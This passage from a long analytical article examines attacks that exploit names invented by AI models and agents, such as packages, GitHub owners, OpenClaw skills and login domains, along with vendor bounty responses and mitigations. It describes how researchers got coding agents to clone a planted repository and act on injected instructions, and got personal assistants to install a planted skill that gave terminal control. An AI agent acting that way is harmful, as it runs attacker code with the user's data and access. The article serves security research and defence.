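The lack of confirmed victims partly reflects how hard a case is to prove. An investigator would have to show that a particular package compromised the machine, that the victim got the name from a model, and that the model had invented it. A registry counts downloads but doesn't record why anyone downloaded the package. A developer who copied a command from a chatbot three weeks before noticing a stolen password may not remember where the command came from.

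Still, if the attack were already common, at least one well-documented case would probably have appeared in the three and a half years since Lanyado published the idea in June 2023. Several security companies now sell protection against malicious packages, and any of them would have a strong commercial reason to announce the first victim.

Coding agents could make the question easier to answer, because they often record the commands they run and the conversation that led to them. Schipper checked one developer's installations with just a script and a month of transcripts. A vendor with access to its agents' logs could compare millions of install commands with the malicious packages in OSV, then check whether the model had supplied any matching names. No AI vendor seems to have published such a comparison.

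## Coding agents that fetch invented names, and how vendors answered the report

When a chatbot suggests an install command, the user has to run it, so a vendor can argue that the user should have checked it first. A coding agent chooses the name, runs the command itself and often reads the files it has downloaded. The HalluSquatting study of July 2026 tested whether an outsider could exploit this. The researchers also reported the attack to the companies involved and published the replies.

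### Repositories newer than the model

The address of a GitHub repository consists of the owner's account name and the repository's name. Any number of accounts can use the same repository name. If a developer asks an agent to clone (download a copy of) `placeholder-tool` without naming the owner, the agent has to supply the account name. If it names an account that doesn't exist, an outsider can create that account and publish a repository there.

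The researchers picked ten popular repositories from 2025 and five from before 2019. They gave six models the name of each repository without the owner's name, asked for a command to clone it, and repeated every request 100 times. The models had no tools for looking anything up. The table shows the share of answers that named the wrong owner.

| Model | Recent repositories, % wrong | Old repositories, % wrong |
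|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3 | 0 |
| All six | 92.4 | 0.9 |

In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model never gave the right owner. Kovacs reports a maximum of 85% for cloning repositories, as does the researchers' own summary, but the maximum in their detailed results is higher.

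The researchers attribute the gap between old and new repositories to training data. The only repositories a model got right were older than its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. For newer ones, it had to guess the owner from the project's name.

These rates are far above the 3.6% to 5.0% that Churilov measured for packages, but Churilov asked ordinary programming questions. HalluSquatting asked about projects that most of the models could not have known, and left out half of the address. A model could have replied that it didn't know the owner, but only 0.2% of the answers contained no usable address, though some had an obvious placeholder such as "username" in place of the owner.

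An attacker can exploit a wrong owner name only if nobody has registered that account. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent repositories, the model named an account that an outsider could register. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the repository. Many of the other wrong answers named existing accounts, so the clone command would either fail or fetch an unrelated project.

As with packages, some of the wrong answers recurred across models. For one repository, all six models produced the same nonexistent address, which accounted for 209 of 600 answers. The models often used the project's name as the owner's name, presumably because many real projects have an account named after them. But only 18 of the 1,616 distinct addresses were both registrable and produced by two or more models.

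### What happened when the agent searched first

An agent can search the web before it clones a repository. To measure the effect of searching, the researchers recorded the commands chosen by two terminal agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, but did not execute the commands.

Gemini CLI (version 0.26.0, running Gemini 2.5 Flash) searched in about 15% of 500 runs on the recent repositories. It found the right address in 10.6% of the runs, always after a search. In 26% of the runs, it chose an address that an outsider could claim, without searching first. Most of the remaining runs produced no address.

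Cursor CLI did much better with most models. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 searched in 59% to 99% of runs and got 1.5% to 8% of the addresses wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs and got 71.5% of the addresses wrong overall. It gave a wrong address in every run where it didn't search and in none where it did.

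The researchers then tried nine ways of wording the request on Cursor CLI, with three of the models and five recent repositories. Of the 1,381 runs that produced an address:

- 939 followed a search, and 62 of those (6.6%) were wrong.
- 442 did not follow a search, and 438 of those (99.1%) were wrong.

The agents chose when to search, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it is easy to see why searching would help. A search can return the project's actual page, which gives the owner's name. Without a search, the model has only a name it has never seen. If searching would have helped equally in the runs where the agent skipped it, requiring agents to always search first would have cut wrong addresses from 36% to about 7%.

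The wording of the request strongly affected whether the agent searched, and the effect differed between models. When the researchers typed "clone" and the name of their main test project, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched in 94% of runs, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. When they asked the agent to print a command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. Users can hardly be expected to know this, so advice on phrasing requests would not help much. A developer who gives the full address, including the owner, avoids the problem.

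The best evidence that the product matters as well as the model comes from two versions of Cursor CLI running the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The January 23, 2026 version rarely searched. It gave an address that an outsider could claim in 65% to 75% of runs, and no usable address in the rest. The April 8 version searched in 95% of runs when the researchers asked it to clone the project, and was wrong in 5.6%. Cursor had cut the rate of a "hallucination" by more than 90% without changing the model. But the new version was still wrong in 90% of runs when the researchers asked it to print the command.

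The researchers suggest making searches compulsory by changing the agent's download tool to block every download until a search has run. But a search doesn't guarantee the right result. One of the recent repositories shared its name with other projects, and agents that searched for it still got the address wrong about half the time with some wordings of the request.

### From a wrong address to running code

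To test the whole attack, the researchers claimed one of these invented addresses, which models often gave for a popular project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They ran 20 trials on each of six coding assistants: Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub's Copilot Chat and Cline. The attack succeeded on all six, in 20% to 65% of trials depending on the assistant.

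These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 trials. A result of 20%, or four successes, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The test is good evidence that the attack can work on each of these products, but with so few trials and only one project, it doesn't reliably show which product is safest.

After cloning the repository, the assistants treated its contents much as they would the real project. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the planted instructions and acted on them without further input from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an ordinary follow-up first, such as a question about how to run the project. No assistant refused to continue because of what the files contained, even when the planted text was crude enough for a simple filter to catch.

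In their ethics statement, the researchers write that the public repository held only a harmless copy of the real project and that they added the hostile material on their own test machine. But elsewhere they write that they briefly put it in the public repository. If the ethics statement is right, GitHub's malware detection never had a chance to block the hostile material, whereas a real attacker would have to get past it.

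The researchers tested personal assistants, which can read their owner's messages and files and act on them, by planting a skill. They ran ten trials on each of five combinations of assistant and model, using OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. Once the skill was on the machine, its code gave the researchers control of the terminal in all ten trials for four of the combinations. For the fifth, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, it did so in four of ten. That combination was the only one that fully inspected the skill's files before running them, and it sometimes refused.

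The success rates for taking control ranged from 40% to 100%. The average was 84%, including the trials in which the assistant did not choose the planted skill.

### Skills: a hallucination or a faulty lookup?

ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, had more than 56,000 skills at the time of the study. Every skill has a title and a unique identifier that the assistant uses to install it. Users normally ask for a skill by its title, so the assistant has to work out the identifier.

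The researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91%), it chose an identifier that an outsider could register. For the second-most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, they also repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. None of the four models chose the right identifier, and in 38 of the 40 trials they chose the same unclaimed one.

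The researchers selected skills whose names were likely to cause trouble, so the 91% is not a failure rate for skills in general. Half of theskills had names containing a word that the assistant tended to drop, so it might shorten `skill-placeholder` to `placeholder`. The other half had titles that differed a lot from their identifiers. For example, a skill titled "Placeholder Web Search" might have the identifier `ph-web-search`.

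I would not call the second kind of error a hallucination. The user has copied the correct title from ClawHub's page, but the identifier can't be worked out from the title, so even a perfect model would have to look it up. A program without AI that turned titles into identifiers by adding hyphens would make the same mistake.

Dropped words are a harder case because the model had the right words and left one out. The researchers suspected that the cause was a guidance file ClawHub supplies to assistants, which uses the word "skill" so often that a model may treat it as filler. They gave the file to six models in ordinary chat products and asked which command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced "skill" with other words throughout the file, the number fell to 17 of 60.

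Ten of those 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time with either version of the file. Without the file, no model dropped the word, but most of them invented other ways to install the skill, some of which an attacker could also exploit. The error therefore came partly from the models and partly from a text file that an engineer could edit in an afternoon, and a bounty rule that excludes all hallucinations would exclude both.

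Searching is also less reliable here than with repositories, because the assistant may install whatever skill ClawHub ranks first. For three skills documented in Chinese, the top ten results for an English request did not include the real skill. The researchers' copy ranked first, with more than twice the score of the second result.

A product can cause the same harm without any model. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity, all built from Microsoft's code editor, inherited its list of recommended extensions. Many of those extensions did not exist in the new editors' registry, so an outsider could have claimed their names. The security company Koi reports in *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* that it uploaded empty placeholders under such names,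 and that more than 1,000 developers installed them because their editor had recommended them.

The names came from a configuration file, so they were not hallucinated. Koi reported the problem to Google in November 2025, and two days later Google at first closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Vendors evidently reject reports about unclaimed names for other reasons too, so removing the hallucination exclusion would not by itself get such reports accepted.

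### How the companies replied

The researchers sent their findings to model makers, agent makers and the platforms that host repositories and skills. Ten had replied by publication, all between February and May 2026. The table groups the replies by the main reason each one gave.

| Main ground | Who replied | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | OpenAI | May 6 | No reward |
| Model behavior | xAI | May 7 | Sent to its safety team |
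| Model behavior in a third-party product | Anthropic | May 7 | Closed as informative |
| Prompt injection excluded | Cursor | March 23 | No reward |
| User trusted the skill | OpenClaw | May 6 | Closed as out of scope |
| Expected platform behavior | GitHub | February 4 | No reward |
| Expected behavior, contained by design | NanoClaw | May 23 | Not a vulnerability |
| Mainly the assistant's problem | ClawHub | May 16 | Considering changes |
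| General risk of language models | Cline | March 4 | Considering changes |
| No decision yet | Google | April 22 | Bug filed with the product team |

ZeroClaw had not answered. None of the ten accepted the attack as a vulnerability in its own product, although Google left the question open.

### Replies based on model behavior

OpenAI repeated its 2023 rule, which excludes the content of model responses unless that content has a verifiable security impact on an in-scope service. It also applied the rule to its Safety Bug Bounty, which it had opened six weeks earlier.

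The reply did not mention that an agent had fetched and run an outsider's code. But the researchers had carried out the full attack only in other companies' products. Their direct tests of OpenAI's models and ChatGPT showed only that the models gave wrong names, so OpenAI could fairly have answered that nobody had demonstrated a security impact on its own services. A report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had cloned a planted repository would test the new program much better. Such a report might also succeed, because TechRadar lists Codex and Claude among the agents that installed packages under unclaimed names in Hertz's experiment, which used names from companies' documentation.

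xAI classed the findings as "model-level issues rather than infrastructure or application vulnerabilities". Its model Grok had appeared in one experiment, in which Cursor CLI running Grok chose the registrable address in 28% of runs. The description is accurate for xAI's part in that experiment, but it says nothing about what should happen when xAI's own products fetch things. OpenAI and xAI both answered the word "hallucination" more than the attack.

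Anthropic described the report as concerning "model output behavior (hallucination of resource identifiers) in third-party agentic applications". It gave three reasons: its program excludes hallucinations, does not cover other companies' products, and excludes dependency hijacking. This is the clearest statement so far of Anthropic's position, since the policy that Piao and colleagues quoted had invited reports on model safety without mentioning false answers.

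The second reason is the strongest, because the researchers carried out the full attack only in products that Anthropic did not make. Their direct tests of Claude showed only that it gave wrong names. The third reason could matter more for future reports. Critics of the hallucination exclusion cite dependency confusion as a precedent, but that argument probably won't work at Anthropic, which excludes dependency hijacking. Even a report about Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, might be rejected for this reason.

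### Replies about prompt injection, trust and expected behavior

Of all the replies, Cursor's fits the demonstrated attack worst. Its rules exclude prompt injection such as "asking the AI to run untrusted instructions", and the company reasoned that this covers asking the agent to clone an untrusted repository. But the user in the experiment asked for a popular repository, and Cursor's agent chose the untrusted address.

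The researchers may have made this response more likely by presenting HalluSquatting as a way of spreading prompt injection, which several of the companies exclude or treat as a known limitation. A narrower report that Cursor downloads a different project from the one the user requested would not have depended on prompt injection.

OpenClaw objected that the attack depends on "a trusted operator installing attacker-controlled skill content". Under its security policy, OpenClaw trusts installed skills and counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attacker also bypasses a safeguard such as an approval step or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). That policy is coherent when a user picks a bad skill, but in these trials the user picked a good skill and the assistant installed a different one, which the user had never chosen to trust.

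OpenClaw also pointed out that the report identified no part of its current code that crossed a security boundary, which is a fair criticism. The errors with titles and dropped words would have been a better basis for the report than the injected instructions, because they arise when the assistant turns a request into an identifier, and its makers could change how it does that.

GitHub wrote that "creating repositories under available names is expected behavior" and that the attack bypassed none of its controls. This is a convincing defense of the hosting platform, because developers constantly make legitimate copies of other people's projects under the same name, and GitHub cannot tell from a new account that a model will later direct people to it.

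GitHub attributed the risk to language models and to "agent/IDE behavior" (an IDE is a code editor). But GitHub also makes Copilot, and the attack succeeded on six assistants, including Copilot Chat. At the time of writing, the researchers listed Copilot among the products whose makers they still planned to inform, so GitHub's reply in February probably concerned only its hosting platform.

NanoClaw replied that anyone who can reach an agent can take all the data the agent can access, and that it therefore isolates agents from each other and from the rest of the machine. Isolation does limit the damage, since the researchers' code never escaped from NanoClaw's container, but the attacker may want the data that a personal assistant can access. NanoClaw also did not fix the original error, so its assistant would still install the wrong skill.

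### Where each company sent the report

Skills best show how each party can treat a report as someone else's responsibility. Suppose OpenClaw, running a Claude model, installs a planted skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Anthropic would answer that the product belongs to someone else, and OpenClaw would answer that the user chose to trust the skill. Ten days after OpenClaw closed the report, ClawHub described the choice of a wrong identifier as a "client-side hardening area", which here means a job for OpenClaw. The two gave different answers about who should act, even though they are part of the same project.

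Each company can defend its part in this. The model maker doesn't control the installer, the assistant's makers don't review the skills, and the marketplace doesn't see the user's original request. But only the assistant has both that request and the name it is about to install, so it is best placed to detect a mismatch.

Two companies also sent the researchers from one department to another. Anthropic referred them to a separate address for research on model behavior, and they had received no reply from it when they published. xAI's bounty program sent them to its safety team, which answered on May 19 with what looks like a form letter. The letter said the team was evaluating reports about the exploitation of its models, and directed people with security vulnerabilities back to the bounty program. Someone reporting an attack that is partly a model error and partly a security problem could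 therefore be sent back and forth between the two teams.

Google makes both Gemini and Gemini CLI, so it could not blame another company's model or agent. It passed the report to the product team, which would "decide if a fix is required". This is the reply one would expect if owning both the model and the agent affects how a vendor responds, but one reply doesn't prove that it does.

### What the companies have changed since

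ClawHub gave the most useful reply. It agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, meaning that bad code could arrive through a trusted source. But it objected that claiming an identifier is not enough to carry out an attack, because its automated checks are supposed to block malicious skills. The researchers concede that they never tested those checks, since their public copies were harmless, but they cite other researchers who found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

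ClawHub was considering changes that closely match the errors in the study: reserving risky identifiers, looking more carefully at new skills whose identifiers resemble existing ones, and making assistants confirm a skill's details before installing it. Cline was vaguer, saying it would consider updates that "display warnings or put guardrails around this behavior".

According to Kovacs, the affected vendors knew of the research before it appeared in July, and the researchers withheld details that attackers could have reused directly. By early December 2026, no vendor seems to have announced a fix in response. The improvement in Cursor CLI came in a version dated 16 days after Cursor rejected the report, but no public information connects the two, and Cursor may have made its agent search more often to give better answers.

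## Invented URLs and wrong security advice

Several companies that rejected the HalluSquatting report cited rules that exclude model behavior or hallucinations. One worry behind such rules is that a vendor that accepts reports of invented package names will then have to accept every false answer related to security. Two other kinds of mistake help to test this worry. Models sometimes send people to web addresses that nobody owns, and they sometimes give wrong security advice.

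### How a login question can lead to a phishing site

Suppose a bank's customer asks a chatbot where to log in. The bank owns `examplebank.test`, which *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) calls the registrable domain, the part of an address that somebody has to register. The domain's owner also controls its subdomains, such as `login.examplebank.test`.

If the model invents a subdomain of the bank's own domain, the link fails and an outsider can't exploit it. But `examplebank-login.test` is a separate domain, and if it is unregistered, anyone can register it. A phisher could put a copy of the bank's login page there and collect passwords. Adding a word to a brand name is an old phishing trick, but phishers usually have to bring victims to the site themselves, for example by email, whereas here the chatbot sends people there.

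The security company Netcraft tested how often this might happen. In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers describe asking models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) reported the experiment on July 3, 2025. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a user saying that they had lost their bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full site addresses, including any subdomain) on 97 domains:

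- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or had no active content.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own. Its figures don't support this, because they count distinct domains rather than answers. If a model names the right domain 19 times and an invented one once, half of the domains are wrong but only 5% of the answers are. Netcraft doesn't report the share of wrong answers, which could be far below a third.

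The count of 28 inactive domains also overstates how many a phisher could obtain, because it includes parked domains, whose owners may not want to sell. Netcraft doesn't count the unregistered ones separately. Still, the test shows that models from a leading company gave wrong login domains in reply to innocent questions. The models did worse on smaller banks and credit unions than on global brands, which fits the idea that models invent more when they have seen less about a company.

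### Live search and existing phishing pages

An assistant that searches the web has less need to guess URLs, but it can link to a phishing page that already exists. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a fake page hosted on Google's free website service.

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) describes the same weakness in seven AI search products, which cited malicious addresses even in answers to harmless queries. The paper's defense reduced the risk but also labeled some safe addresses as malicious. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) examines a related problem, in which models write known scam addresses into code.

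Nobody seems to have published a 2026 repeat of Netcraft's test on commercial assistants with live search. Search probably reduces invented login domains, as it reduced wrong repository addresses in the HalluSquatting tests. Existing phishing pages would then be the larger problem, which search engines had long before they used language models.

### Invented domains that phishers later registered

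The closest thing to a larger repeat is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026. Unit 42 put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two unnamed small commercial models from 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different URLs, and 37% of them led nowhere.

That rate says little about ordinary login questions, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke inventions. Many asked for obscure services that might not exist, such as a test version of a postal marketplace's payment system. Most of the dead URLs were also useless to an attacker:

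| What the model got wrong | Share of dead URLs |
|---|---|
| The page, on a real domain | 49.7% |
| The subdomain, under a real domain | 39.5% |
| The whole domain, which nobody had registered | 10.8% |

Unit 42 says it found about 250,000 unregistered domains, but in its own breakdown only about 87,600 URLs had an unregistered domain. Each URL has only one domain, so both figures can't be right. The smaller number, though still large, is the safer upper limit.

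Some invented domains recurred. On March 8, 2026, both models produced URLs on the same unregistered domain, which resembled that of a postal service's online marketplace. The domain appeared at every randomness setting, including the lowest. Someone registered it 23 days later and put up a phishing site that collected card details and identity documents. In another case, an attacker registered an invented postal domain after 51 days and used it to distribute a malicious Android app.

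These attacks were real, but their link to hallucination is uncertain. Unit 42 argues that the marketplace attacker got the domain from a model's predictions, as the researchers had. Its evidence is that the attacker built the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, but this doesn't show whether a model suggested the name. Phishers have long combined brands with plausible words, and a watchlist of tens of thousands of such combinations will match some of their choices by chance.

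One attacker had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. So a phisher can arrive at the same name as a model without using one. Unit 42 does not report the share of domains on its watchlist that phishers registered, or identify any victim who reached one of these sites through a model's answer.

### Scripts and plugins at addresses an attacker could claim

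Invented addresses can also end up inside software. Web pages often load scripts from other servers, and the visitor's browser runs them. If a developer copies code that loads a script from an unregistered domain, whoever registers that domain can run code in every visitor's browser.

Li and Gao found that between 1.7% and 3.4% of the domains in code from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3.1 models were available to register or buy. One of them, `camanjs.com`, had belonged to the makers of an image-editing package that people still downloaded 433 times a week. The makers had let the domain expire, so GPT-4o-mini's information was out of date rather than invented.

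Attackers can also exploit invented URLs through content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular files on servers around the world. Some of these networks serve any file from any npm package named in the link, so a model can write a link that points to a real network but names an invented package. If an attacker publishes a package with that name on npm, the network will fetch and deliver the attacker's file.

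Li and Gao found 24 such packages in GPT-4o-mini's output, 37 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and 184 and 200 in the two Llama models'. These are small numbers for a study with more than 400,000 prompts. But npm's new default of skipping install scripts wouldn't help against these packages, because nobody installs them.

The worst results came from configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. These files list plugins, which the service downloads and runs. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins the models named did not exist. Attackers could not have claimed most of these invented names, because only 15% to 35% of the account names involved were open to registration. All four models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

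A dead script link may also be harder to notice than a failed installation. The page may still load with one feature broken, so the link could stay in place. An attacker can then register the domain after the developer has used it, without having to predict the name in advance.

### Package versions that are vulnerable or don't exist

A model can name the right package and still recommend a version with known vulnerabilities. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow to ten models released between April 2025 and March 2026. They asked each model to write the version number next to every package it used, then looked up those versions in a public vulnerability database.

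Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included a version with at least one known vulnerability. These figures include versions the models didn't name. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted its vulnerabilities. This is probably why Django 6.0.1 is the most common vulnerable version in their results, since Django's developers released it in January 2026, after the training data of nine of the ten models ended.

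GPT-5.4 gives the clearest picture because it specified a version for 95% of its packages, and 46% of its tasks included a vulnerable version. When the researchers asked it for a separate file listing the packages, it specified versions for only 6% of them, and 28% of the tasks included a vulnerable version. With so few versions specified, the second result mostly reflects the newest releases. The model's tendency to choose older versions therefore seems to add about 18 percentage points to the vulnerability rate.

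The sample also contains only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a recorded vulnerability may not be exploitable in a particular program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are an upper limit on the danger.

Models from different companies make the same bad version choices, just as they invent some of the same package names. When models specified a version of the networking package `requests`, they chose 2.31.0 75% of the time, although it has known vulnerabilities and more than 50 versions have been published. Most of the vulnerabilities in the versions the models chose were public before their training data ended.

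About 11% of the version numbers matched no published release. Several models recommended version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, but the real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. These versions are hallucinated, but only someone with publishing rights to the package can upload a new version. Li and Gao suggest that an attacker could ask the owner for those rights. That would be a separate and much harder attack, and anyone who managed it could do damage without a model's help.

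Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the model providers and to makers of coding assistants. OpenAI's support staff treated the problem as a missing feature, replying that "right now there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions" and that they would forward the feedback to the product team.

### Wrong answers to ordinary security questions

People also ask chatbots how to protect their accounts and computers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 such questions from a large collection of real conversations and asked five models each question ten times. They listed what a correct answer to each question should contain, and three models scored the answers against that list from 1 to 10.

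| Model | Questions with an average score of 7 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% |

The commercial models had web search available, as they do by default. Their good results suggest that plainly bad advice is now fairly rare in leading products. But an average over ten answers can be good even if one of them is bad, and the checklists may have missed some errors.

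Some mistakes were simple. Llama 4 wrongly claimed that Google's workplace software can automatically delete inactive accounts, and it once mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. Others were harder to judge. Claude gave two different answers when asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe, and both scored at least 9. In one run it said that HTTPS provides encryption and confirms the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

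Kim and colleagues also describe two answers from Gemini about file permissions on Linux. Both gave the same default settings, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. The answer without that recommendation might expose somebody's files on a shared computer but be reasonable on a machine with one user. A bounty reviewer would have to know the user's circumstances to decide whether the omission was a flaw.

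### The three kinds of mistake compared

| Question | Invented package | Invented domain | Wrong security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker claim something in advance? | Often, unless the registry blocks the name | Yes, if the whole domain is free | Usually not |
| Does the same mistake recur? | Many names do, some in every model tested | Some do, but the evidence is thinner | Bad versions do; other advice varies |
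| Does a person have to act? | No, if an agent installs it | Usually for phishing; not for a script or an agent | A person or an agent has to apply the advice |
| Can the vendor check it against a list? | Yes, for existence | Yes, for registration; only partly for ownership | Yes for versions; rarely for other advice |

An attacker can claim an invented domain in advance, just as they can an invented package name. However, the evidence that invented names recur is weaker for domains than for packages. In Li and Gao's study, the overlap between the four models' invented domains averaged only 0.7%, while Unit 42 gives examples of two models inventing the same domain but no overall rate.

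Phishing also depends more on the victim's actions than a malicious package does. Malware in a package can run as soon as a program loads it, whereas a person who reaches a phishing page still has to enter a password, and a password manager may not fill it in because the domain is wrong. Agents remove some of this protection. Unit 42 points out that an agent that fetches an invented address may act on whatever it finds there without a person deciding anything.

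Checking also works less well for domains. A vendor can check whether a domain is registered before showing the link, which would catch invented domains that are still unregistered. As with packages, this check no longer helps once a phisher has registered the domain. The vendor then has to know which domains the brand really owns, and no complete list exists.

Wrong security advice can be possible to check even when it gives an attacker nothing to register. A vendor can compare a version number with a vulnerability database, and an invented CVE number would be just as easy to look up. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of safer versions in advance, the share of tasks with a vulnerable version fell from 46% to 11%.

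### If bad advice counts, does every error count?

The vendors' fear of a slippery slope is reasonable, because almost any mistake in code or advice can weaken security, and such mistakes are far more common than invented packages. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 12% to 65% of generated code samples contain a security weakness, depending on the model and the task. If a vendor accepted a report for every recommendation of a vulnerable version, GPT-5.4's answers to those 1,000 questions alone would have produced 462 reports.

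Filtering by severity wouldn't help much, because about two-thirds of the vulnerable versions GPT-5.4 gave were rated high or critical. Even people who take invented domains seriously don't always consider them bugs. An article on the internet infrastructure site CircleID calls phantom squatting a serious form of abuse, but argues that it comes from how language models generate text and is not a bug for security experts to fix.

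Critics can reply that claimable names are a limited class. A rule could cover only answers that direct a person or program to a named resource that has no legitimate owner and that an outsider can obtain. A reviewer could check most of this in public records without judging the quality of the advice. The rule would cover invented packages, whole domains, GitHub accounts and packages inside delivery links. It would exclude vulnerable versions, nonexistent versions, invented CVE numbers and loose file permissions.

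The reply survives most of the difficult cases, but some of them change the rule:

- **Expired names.** `camanjs.com` was once correct, so the model did not invent it. An attacker can still buy it, and the danger is the same. The rule should therefore depend on whether an outsider can claim the name, and not on whether the model hallucinated.
- **Shared websites.** An outsider normally can't claim a missing page on somebody else's domain. But on a free hosting service, anyone may be able to create a page at an unused address, as the fake Wells Fargo page illustrates. Reviewers would have to look at who can obtain the exact address, not just at who owns the domain.
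- **Other kinds of names.** Email addresses and social media accounts can also be free for an attacker to take. They make the class larger, but the same test applies to them.
- **Names that attackers already hold.** Once a phisher registers an invented domain, it is no longer free, although the danger has grown. The rule would have to include names that were free until an attacker took them, which can be hard to tell apart from ordinary phishing sites.

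Vendors could also object that the line is arbitrary, because recommending a vulnerable version may do more harm than inventing a domain that nobody ever registers. The harm may be greater, but the two mistakes give attackers different opportunities. An old version exposes the user to a flaw that is already publicly documented and usually has a maintainer responsible for it, while an invented name lets an attacker choose what the user receives, with no public record to warn about it beforehand.

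The bounded class is still very large. Even Unit 42's lower figure allows for tens of thousands of unregistered domains from two models, and Netcraft rejects registering them all in advance because the variations are endless. Vendors would therefore still need the same filters that could limit reports of invented packages, such as requiring a minimum recurrence rate and rejecting duplicates.

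## Who can prevent the harm, and how well the remedies work

Four parties could do something about an invented package name: the company that trains the model, the company that builds the coding agent, the registry, and whoever installs the package. Vendors argue that nobody can fix the problem, because a model contains no faulty line of code to correct. If they were right, a bounty rule for claimable names would be of little use. Most of the remedies researchers have tested work much better before an attacker registers the name than afterward.

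### Training a model to stop inventing names

The 2024 study of package hallucinations tested one remedy, training two small open models further on answers without invented names. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues, this cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7% and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%. But the models also became much worse at coding. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

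Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested a more targeted method called adaptive unlearning, which trains a model on its own answers:

1. The model answers programming questions and lists the packages that each answer needs.
2. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's index.
3. Training makes the names in the index more likely and the missing names less likely. It also holds the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
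4. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

An early version did not hold the rest of the text in place, and the model's coding ability deteriorated badly. The full method did much better:

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
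| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The test was narrow, though. The researchers trained each model on 20 Python questions chosen because they provoked inventions, then tested it on 40 variants of those questions written by ChatGPT. The results show that the effect persists when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to different programming tasks. The researchers also lacked the resources to train a frontier-sized model this way.

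Even so, Spracklen and colleagues propose the method as a way for vendors to deal with hallucinations that users report between releases, which is close to what vendors say they can't do. It may also work best on the names the model produces most often, which matter most, because the training uses the model's own output and would include those names more often than others, but nobody seems to have tested this.

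### Allowing only listed names

A language model writes one word fragment at a time and gives every possible next fragment a score. PackMonitor, the system built by Liu, Liu and colleagues, detects `pip install` inside a block of code. From there to the end of the line, it gives a score of minus infinity to any fragment that cannot lead to a listed package name, so the model can't choose it. If the list contained only `pandas` and `pillow`, the model could follow `p` with `a` or `i` but not `y`, and it could end the name only after completing one of those names.

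With PackMonitor and a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI, five open models from 2023 and 2024 invented no package names in install commands. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. The models' coding scores did not change, but this is weak evidence that PackMonitor does not make answers worse, because it does nothing until the model writes an install command.

The zero is guaranteed by design, but it means only that every name was on the list. That leaves several gaps:

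- **New packages.** By Churilov's count, PyPI had roughly 150,000 more names in July 2026 than PackMonitor's list. A model restricted to the older list could not recommend the newer packages, however good they were.
- **Other places where names appear.** The researchers tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers. They did not cover the files that list a project's packages, the files that describe how to build a container, or the work of coding agents.
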